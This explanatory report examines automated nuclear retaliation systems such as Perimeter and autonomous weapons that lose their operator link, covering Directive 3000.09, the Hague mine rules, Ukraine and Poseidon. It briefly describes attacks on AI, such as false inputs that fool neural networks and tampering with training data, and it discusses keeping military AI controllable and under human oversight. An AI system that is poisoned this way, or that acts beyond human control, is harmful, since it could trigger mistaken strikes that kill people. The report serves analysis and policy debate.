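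The Petrov case is weak evidence that humans are safer than machines, though people often tell it as proof. Petrov was far from certain, and another officer might have passed the warning on. Even then, Soviet leaders would have had to decide what to do. The case is much better evidence about the computer, which was wrong at its highest level of confidence. In a fully automatic system, that warning could have been enough to trigger a launch. A person could also consider that five missiles would be a strange way to begin a nuclear war, which the sensors did not measure. Programmers can add a rule for small attacks, but not for failures that nobody has thought of.

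Horowitz and colleagues call automation "brittle" because it lacks people's flexibility in situations its designers did not expect. In 2007, for example, a software fault caused eight F-22 fighters to lose navigation, fuel subsystems and some communications when they crossed the international date line.

### Testing for a war that has not happened

Engineers usually train modern AI on many examples, but there are none of a nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed state. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS, adds that there are few benchmarks for judging an automated retaliation system. Such a system might do well in simulations and still fail in a real crisis.

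A long record of safe operation would be only weak evidence that a false launch is unlikely. If the chance of a false launch is *p* each year, the chance of *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Thirty years without a false launch would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a rate above about 10% a year. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 years would take about 30,000 years. Even these figures overstate the evidence, because most of those years would contain no crisis and so would not test the system in the conditions where it matters. Simulations can supply many more trials, but they mostly test for problems that their designers have imagined.

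An enemy would also try to make the system fail. Horowitz and colleagues describe false data that cause a neural network to misidentify its input with high confidence, and tampering with training data so that a system learns the wrong thing. An attacker might want to trigger a launch against a third country or prevent retaliation against itself. Disconnecting the system from the internet would help but not be enough, since the Stuxnet attack reached an Iranian nuclear facility that was also offline.

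*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) cites war games that Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran with officers, officials and academics. Many players who could hack their opponent's nuclear command system did so during a crisis. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with this ability went on to launch a nuclear attack. So a vulnerability in a command system can be dangerous even if it never causes a false launch, because it may tempt the other side to strike.

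Horowitz and colleagues judged in 2019 that machine learning was not mature enough for nuclear operations without human control. AI has since improved so much that this description of the technology is out of date. However, better models do not supply data from real nuclear attacks or remove the enemy's incentive to deceive them, and they may be harder to inspect. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) warns that people would understand a learned system's decisions less well than those of a hard-coded system such as Perimeter.

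### Who would automate, and what could help

Horowitz and colleagues expect automation to appeal most to states that doubt their ability to retaliate. Such a state may prefer a risk of accidental war to a risk of being disarmed. A government that fears a coup might also automate its forces so that it needs to trust only a few people. This reasoning fits the Soviet fear of decapitation and suggests that the United States, with its submarines, has less to gain from a dead hand than most nuclear powers.

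They see good uses for automation elsewhere in nuclear command. Software that sorts sensor data quickly could give leaders more time, and automatic relays could carry a genuine order through a damaged network. Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), whom Lowther and McGiffin quote, suggests that machine learning could improve early warning, help analysts compare intelligence from different sources and protect command systems from cyber attacks. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, whose work Schwartz and Horowitz summarise, would also use AI to find weaknesses in a country's own command network and to verify arms control agreements from satellite images. They insist on a human in the loop for any use of nuclear weapons.

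Most of these uses are fairly safe because mistakes are recoverable. If a security scan misses a flaw, the network is no less secure than it was before. Early warning is harder to judge because better detection could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks, but RSIS warns that AI's speed may shorten the time for deliberation and diplomacy. Faster detection helps only if leaders use the extra minutes to check the warning.

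### Throwing the steering wheel from the car

A dead hand is supposed to make retaliation certain. A separate argument for automation is that it could make a threat more believable before any war has started. Suppose one nuclear power threatens to use a nuclear weapon unless another backs down in a dispute over a third country. Carrying out the threat would probably bring retaliation, so the target may reasonably conclude that no sane leader would do it.

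The economist Thomas Schelling compared such contests to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Schwartz and Horowitz apply this to nuclear weapons. A leader who hands the launch decision to a computer has partly thrown away the wheel, because a computer does not take the consequences of a nuclear war into account unless someone has programmed it to.

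Let *C* be the target's loss from backing down, *D* its loss from a nuclear strike, and *p* the chance that defiance leads to a strike. A target that minimises its expected losses backs down when *p* × *D* is greater than *C*. Because *D* is enormous, even a small rise in *p* can change its decision.

There are two serious difficulties. The other side must be able to see the commitment, as the other driver in a game of chicken must see the steering wheel thrown out of the car. But a state is unlikely to publish the source code of its launch system, and it could gain by pretending to have one. The commitment must also be hard to undo. If the leader can switch the system off, the target can hope that the leader will do so at the last moment. If nobody can switch it off, neither side can back down once both have automated, and nobody can stop the system after a false alarm. Soviet planners rejected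 the first version of Perimeter because of the false-alarm problem.

### Three experiments on automated threats

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the argument on the British public and members of Parliament. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030, and that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. This warning did not mention nuclear weapons. Participants then read a version with an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon at the first sign of such an attack. Putin would decide whether to launch in the human-controlled version, while in the automated version Russian AI would launch the weapon if early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or aircraft.

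| Study | Participants | Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Support for crossing the line | Perceived risk of accidental use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, September 2023 | 800 UK adults | 12.3 points higher with automation | Lower | More than 13 points higher |
| 2, February 2024 | About 1,060 UK adults | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 3, October 2024 | 117 MPs | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

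In the first study, 20% of participants who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9% of those who read about the human-controlled one. The wording may have contributed to this difference, since it stated that a computer, "rather than Putin", would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that phrase for the second and third studies. The effect on credibility remained among the public, but the effect on willingness to back down was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

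Puzzlingly, automation made MPs more willing to back down without making them think a nuclear strike was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for a machine, which nobody can bargain with, and so more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. Or MPs may have thought that retreating would be easier to justify to voters if the threat was automated and unprecedented. Both explanations are plausible, but the study tested neither. The nine-percentage-point difference also amounts to only about ten of the 117 participants.

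Making an explicit nuclear threat, a simpler step, had more consistent effects. In the first study, the share of participants who thought nuclear use more likely than not rose from 35% after the vague threat to 56% after an explicit one. Among MPs, both explicit threats were significantly more credible and more effective than the vague one, though most differences were modest.

These experiments provide little evidence about whether a dead hand would deter a nuclear attack. The scenario was an offensive threat meant to protect a conquest, and the trigger was a NATO military action detected by Russian sensors. Lowther and McGiffin want to automate retaliation for an attack on the United States. That threat is already fairly credible, so automation can strengthen it less. Participants also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on, which would be one of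 the hardest things to establish in a real crisis. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that a target may hesitate even if it only suspects that the system exists. That is reasonable, but their experiments did not vary how sure participants were.

They conclude that NATO countries should not build such systems, even though others may be tempted to. They recommend forces that can survive a first strike, sanctions against states that automate launch, war games to prepare for automated threats, and a binding agreement to prohibit such systems.

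### Promises of human control

Several nuclear powers have promised to keep humans in control, but their promises differ in scope. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". France and Britain have a broader policy, which covers "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review used similar language. The broader wording also covers the warnings and assessments that leaders receive before they decide.

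Congress included a related statement of policy in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. Under this policy, AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. The policy is less strict about the information that reaches the president.

Schwartz and Horowitz list China, France, Britain and the United States as countries that have committed to human control, but not Russia. This is a large gap because Russia still has Perimeter.

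On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution on AI in NC3 systems, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of these systems and urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that AI will not autonomously initiate decisions to use nuclear weapons. The resolution is not legally binding.

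No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. According to RSIS, Russia argued that the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for NC3. France and Britain opposed the resolution even though it cited their own policy approvingly, so a vote against it is poor evidence that a state wants to automate launch.

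The Assembly put the subject on the agenda for its 2026 session. In December 2026, the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). The states that would have to change their practice have resisted the UN text.

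New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* calls the Biden-Xi statement "low-hanging fruit", because leaders are unlikely to want a computer to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. That is probably right for most leaders in peacetime. A promise could still matter in a crisis, when a losing or frightened government might see an advantage in automation, but other states would find it very hard to check whether that government was keeping its promise.

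The meaning of "human control" is also unsettled. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) finds little clarity about national positions or about terms such as "human in the loop" and "meaningful human control". For example, in Lowther and McGiffin's system, a president would choose the responses in advance and could switch the system on, so a government could claim that a human had made the decision even if no human had looked at the warning that set off the launch.

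### When the person deciding has bad information

Leaving the final decision to a human offers little protection if that person depends on a faulty machine. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence crews shot down two friendly aircraft. Horowitz and colleagues recount that people had the final authority to fire in both cases, but trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar systems. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question". This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In flight-simulator experiments, participants with a very good but imperfect automated system also missed faults that it did not report, and followed it even when their training suggested that the aircraft might be in danger.

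People can also trust a system too little. They often lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it still outperforms human forecasters. An officer who had seen several false alarms might dismiss a real warning. People have to be trained to judge when to trust a system, which is difficult if the event the system is meant to detect has never occurred.

Bad information can also build up long before a crisis. In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz write that officials gave it selective data that tended to confirm their fears. Its biased results contributed to the 1983 war scare, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during NATO's Able Archer exercise. The program could not launch weapons, but it could make war more likely by making its users' suspicions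 look like an independent finding.

A person in the loop is a useful safeguard to the extent that they can get information that does not come from the machine. Petrov had little information, but he did not accept the warning just because the computer rated it as reliable. If AI prepares the warning, the intelligence summary and the list of options, a president may see three apparently separate reasons to act that all come from the same mistake.

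AI outside the nuclear command system also matters. Scharre and Depp reported in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026) that nuclear operations were taking "a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI. Work continued on uses such as cyber security for NC3, but the department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. It had recently used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning for operations in Iran. A rule that covered only NC3 could miss an error in such analysis, even if the analysis later shaped a nuclear decision. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* calls for understanding how AI affects every system that intersects with nuclear command, and warns that no current simulation can capture the whole enterprise in a real crisis.

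The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, proposes that each nuclear-armed state conduct a "fail-safe review" of its own forces. The reviews would examine safeguards against unauthorised, accidental or mistaken use, including use after a false warning or a cyber attack. NTI uses "fail-safe" broadly, to cover measures that make such use less likely as well as systems that hold fire when something fails. A state could carry out a review without showing its secrets to an adversary, so the proposal is more practical than a treaty that depends on inspecting launch software. A review could trace where each AI tool's output goes and check whether leaders would also receive evidence independent of that tool.

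## Autonomous weapons that lose contact with their operators

An armed drone that takes orders by radio will sooner or later stop receiving them. An enemy may jam the signal, a hill may block it or a part may break. The drone cannot wait indefinitely for the signal to return, because it is using up fuel and, if it is an aircraft, has to keep flying. Designers therefore program its response in advance, which is called its lost-link behaviour.

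When a drone loses contact with its operator, the broken link provides no evidence about whether the vehicle ahead is a tank or a bus. A broken link was more informative for a Soviet nuclear command post, because silence from Moscow was at least weak evidence that missiles had destroyed the Soviet leadership.

| Lost-link behaviour | Default | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Land or self-destruct | Fail-safe | The owner loses the weapon, and an enemy may recover it |
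| Return to base | Fail-safe | It needs navigation that still works under jamming |
| Loiter until the link returns | Fail-safe while the fuel lasts | It needs another rule for when the fuel runs low |
| Continue to a target a person has chosen | Disputed | Nobody can call off the attack |
| Search for and attack new targets | Fail-deadly | Software chooses whom or what to attack |

The order runs from least to most dangerous for people the weapon should not hit. The order is rough because a drone that destroys itself over a town can also kill.

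### An attack that nobody can call off

It is disputed whether a drone is fail-deadly if it continues to a chosen target after losing contact. The dispute arises because the same drone with the same software could be fail-deadly or not, depending on what the operator had decided when the link failed. If the operator had already ordered the strike, the drone is like a shell in flight, and the design is not fail-deadly in the strict sense because the jamming did not cause the attack. If the operator had only marked the target and was still deciding whether to strike, the design is fail-deadly because the lost link triggers an attack that the operator had not ordered.

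Even in the first case, an operator who loses contact can no longer watch the video and steer the drone away if a child appears or the soldiers surrender. The law of war requires attackers to cancel a strike once it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Losing this ability matters much more when the drone has half an hour left to fly than when it is two seconds from impact.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, from July 2026, describes weapons with differing degrees of autonomy. Early versions of the American Switchblade 600, a loitering munition (a drone that circles and then dives on its target), could pursue a selected target after losing the data link. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, finds and attacks radar transmitters by itself. A 2021 UN report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya attacking convoys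 and retreating fighters without a data connection to their operators. Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous, but the manufacturer disputes this.

The distinction can also become unclear during a single flight. In an example from the same article, a commander sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones search for tanks one by one, they may well find some that were never in the formation, and it is unclear whether the drones are still attacking the target the commander chose.

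### What the Pentagon requires when the link fails

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, sets out American policy on these weapons and classifies them by whether an operator or the weapon selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning that a person can stop them before the damage becomes unacceptable.

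The earlier version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), included a rule for jamming. "In the event of degraded or lost communications", semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not select and engage targets that an authorised person had not already selected. A drone could therefore continue to a chosen target but not search for new ones.

The 2023 text omits that sentence. The remaining rule is more general and applies to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. A weapon must complete its attack within a time, an area and other limits that match what its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". A weapon with no link cannot obtain that input, so it must stop if it cannot stay within those limits, but the directive does not require it to stop just because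 it has lost the link.

Dropping the 2012 sentence probably has only a modest practical effect. A semi-autonomous drone designed to start choosing targets when jammed would have an autonomous mode, so under the 2023 text senior officials would normally have to review and approve it before formal development and again before fielding. Even in 2012, a design that broke the jamming rule could go to senior review. But engineers could read directly in the old sentence what the drone must not do, and now they have to work it out from the definitions.

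Several classes of weapon do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or ships, or deployed uncrewed ones, by attacking objects rather than people;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some electronic jamming, against objects.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. Mines are outside the directive altogether.

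The directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of "failure", and requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. It adds that this does not mean reducing risk as far as possible "by never engaging targets". Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that never engaging may be the right answer for a weapon that nobody can meaningfully control. It also criticises the 2023 text for dropping references to "loss of control" to unauthorised parties, which is only partly fair because the text still requires protection against unauthorised interference. Its criticism of the central standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is stronger, because neither version defines the phrase.

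The directive is also due to change. As of March, its latest update dated from January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a new version within 90 days, followed by annual reviews. That deadline passed in early September and there is still no public sign of a new text, so the 2023 version appears to remain in force.

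The same memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. This standard is hard to apply to a weapon built to fight without a communications link. A strict reading would rule out most entries at the dangerous end of the table, while a loose one could count limits set before launch as control.

Some in Congress and outside analysts want other changes. Senator Ruben Gallego's office released a letter asking how a hurried revision would protect American troops, allies and civilians. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets should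 count as a weapon system. This matters when a weapon loses contact with its operator, because a "target a person has chosen" may be one they accepted from a software-generated list a minute before launch.

### Mines that had to switch themselves off

Naval mines raised the same problem more than a century ago. A drifting contact mine can sink any ship that touches it, and nobody can disarm it remotely when the war ends. The eighth Hague Convention of 1907 forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless "one hour at most after the person who laid them ceases to control them". Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose from their moorings, and torpedoes must do so if they miss.

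The convention makes the weapon fail-safe by requiring it to become harmless within an hour after its operator loses control of it. The timer is on board the weapon, so an enemy cannot jam it.

Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, agreed in 1996, set reliability requirements for self-destruct mechanisms in anti-personnel mines scattered by artillery or aircraft. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that disables it, such as a battery that runs down, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. If one mine in ten survives the first mechanism, the backup can fail in only one of every hundred survivors. A battery that runs down is a good backup because the mine can't work without power, whereas a self-destruct charge has to detonate at the right moment.

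For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol requires similar mechanisms only "to the extent feasible". Thirty days is also a long time for people who have to cross the field. Still, the drafters set a time limit and a maximum failure rate, which an inspector can test, instead of accepting a general promise of human judgment.

### How much harm a faulty weapon can do

Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the 2012 directive, makes the best-known case against weapons that nobody can stop. He set it out in a 2016 report, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, and in a chapter called "Failing Deadly" in his book *Army of None* (2018). He compares the damage that autonomous weapons and people can each do before a human regains control, without assuming that the weapons fail more often.

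A person has to act before a semi-autonomous weapon attacks each new target, so a fault may cause one wrong attack before somebody notices. A supervised weapon can make several wrong attacks before its operator notices and stops it. An autonomous weapon that has lost contact can keep attacking until it runs out of ammunition or fuel. If it makes *r* wrong attacks an hour, carries *M* munitions and is out of control for *T* hours, the number of wrong attacks is at most the smaller of *r* × *T* and *M*. Losing the link raises *T* from seconds or minutes to the rest of the flight.

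For a drone that carries one warhead and is destroyed with it, *M* is 1, so this part of the argument is fairly weak. Scharre's other point, that every copy of a program has the same flaws while people make different mistakes, matters more there. Suppose an army launches 1,000 drones and each has a 1% chance of attacking the wrong thing. If the faults are independent, about ten will do so, and practically never more than 30. If the cause is one software flaw that has a 1% chance of appearing in the conditions of the day, then on 99 days out of 100 no drone attacks the wrong thing, and on the other day all 1,000 do. The average is ten in both cases. In the second case, the army would have little warning from its previous operations and could stop the attack only if it had a working link.

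Scharre's main example is the Patriot shootdowns in the 2003 Iraq war, which also illustrate automation bias. On 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. According to the British inquiry, the system had classified the aircraft as a missile homing in on the battery's radar, and the device that should have identified the Tornado as friendly was not working. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so another battery had to relay its contact with headquarters. The inquiry thought a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped the Patriot crew recognise the Tornado.

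On 2 April, another Patriot unit killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. The system had displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. In Scharre's account, an officer ordered the launchers made ready, and because the system was in automatic-fire mode, they fired without a separate order to shoot.

Both crews were in contact with their weapons, so the shootdowns don't show how a machine behaves after losing its link. They do show the danger of misidentification when friendly aircraft greatly outnumber enemy missiles. A Defense Science Board task force counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the campaign and nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles. A system that mistook one flight in 4,500 for a missile would have produced about as many false detections as there were engagements of real missiles.

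A modern battery of this kind, in automatic mode with a crew watching, would apparently be among the defensive weapons that Directive 3000.09 exempts from senior review. The exemption exists because people cannot react fast enough to a salvo of missiles, but it also covers one of the few kinds of autonomous weapon with a record of killing friendly troops.

### The enemy's off switch

The military objection to fail-safe drones is that an enemy can defeat a whole fleet by jamming it if each drone lands or goes home whenever it loses its signal. Jammers often cost less than the weapons they stop. A nuclear arsenal that fails impotent has the same weakness. War on the Rocks makes this case against fail-safe drones for the western Pacific, where American forces may have to fight without reliable communications. It emphasizes the judgment people exercise before launch, and notes that Directive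 3000.09 prohibits no type of autonomous weapon.

Most of the evidence comes from Ukraine. Small attack drones often lose their signal in the last few hundred metres of flight, where jamming is heaviest and the ground can block the signal as they descend. Engineers have responded by adding last-stage guidance. The operator marks a target on the video, and software then tracks it and steers the drone to impact even if the link fails.

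Kateryna Bondar, in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), reported that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At those rates, an army needs five to ten drones per hit without the software and fewer than two with it. The size of the gain is uncertain because the figures do not come from a controlled trial, and crews may use the drones with the software on easier targets. A February 2025 study by the Royal United Services Institute estimated that 60–80% of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets, which implies a somewhat higher hit rate without the software, of 20–40%. It also found that most hits on armoured vehicles did not destroy them. Even so, the advantage is probably large enough that no army under heavy jamming would willingly give it up.

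This is evidence for letting a drone continue to a target that a person has chosen, but it has little bearing on whether drones should search for their own. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, the attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators still selected the final targets on their screens, according to Just Security, though the drones could correct their course after losing the signal. Russia's V2U drone seems to go further. Ukrainian intelligence describes it as able to find, select and attack targets without an operator, but that is one side's account of its enemy's weapon, and it doesn't include a rate of mistaken attacks.

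Both armies now also fly drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable. Radio jamming cannot affect the cable, so the operator keeps control until impact. The cable adds weight, can snag and usually limits the range to a few tens of kilometres. The off-switch argument therefore does not show that autonomy is necessary for short attacks, but it is much stronger for long flights and for the open sea.

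The risk of error also depends on the setting. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them, but not in close combat on the ground. When Ramos was a Ranger platoon leader in Afghanistan in 2009, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position. He authorised them to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped him, but even though the error was human, he wants software to inform such decisions, not make them. A drone out of contact in a city has to judge the same kind of scene with fewer sources of information, and it cannot radio anyone if it hits the wrong people.

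### Poseidon

Russia's Poseidon is a nuclear-powered underwater drone, the size of a very large torpedo, designed to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. Vladimir Putin presented it in March 2018 as a weapon that missile defences could not stop. In October 2025, he said that a submarine had launched one and that the drone's reactor had run for a time. Estimates of the warhead's yield range from about two megatons to 100 megatons. The higher figure comes from some Russian media reports, and most Western analysts doubt it.

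Very little is known about how anyone would control a Poseidon drone after launch. Sea water blocks most radio signals, and the very low frequencies that do get through carry little information. Sound travels slowly and can reveal the drone's position. A drone running deep and fast must therefore steer itself for most of the journey. There is no public information about whether it can receive an order to turn back, or what it does if no order comes. Stories that a Poseidon could lie on the seabed for months and attack when its signals stop are guesswork.

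If Russia launches its Poseidon torpedo on an order against a fixed target, it is close to a ballistic missile, which also continues to a target that a person chose. If Poseidon instead waited offshore and treated a loss of contact as permission to attack, it would be fully fail-deadly. No person would have to act before it attacked, unlike in a British submarine or, as far as anyone knows, in Perimeter's bunker.

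Even with the milder version, leaders who launched a Poseidon on a false warning might have no way to correct their mistake. At 100 kilometres an hour, which is within the range of published estimates, the weapon would need just over four days to travel 10,000 kilometres, compared with half an hour for a land-based missile. Because leaders would have days to discover the error, a recall order would be more useful for a Poseidon than for any missile, but it would also be harder to deliver.

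### What the UN talks propose

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which contains the rules on scattered mines. Their group of experts works by consensus, so a single state can block a text. In its 2023 report, the group said that states should, where necessary, limit the types of targets a weapon can engage and the "duration, geographical scope, and scale" of its operation. Later working drafts pair these limits with ways for a weapon to destroy or deactivate itself.

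Limits on time and area suit the lost-link problem because a weapon can apply them without contact with its operator. They overlap with what Directive 3000.09 already requires, which may make them acceptable to the United States, although it has opposed negotiating new international law. They are less demanding than the ban that Human Rights Watch and many governments want on weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control. An enemy could interfere with an area limit by sending the weapon false satellite-navigation signals, but would find it harder to interfere with the clock that enforces a time limit.

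The UN secretary-general called for a binding treaty by 2026. In July 2026, Just Security judged that the talks had made modest progress but had not met their main goals, partly because states still disagreed about what an autonomous weapon is. The agreed language also does not specify how long a weapon may keep attacking after its operator loses contact, whereas the 1907 Hague Convention on naval mines required drifting mines to become harmless within an hour of leaving their operator's control.
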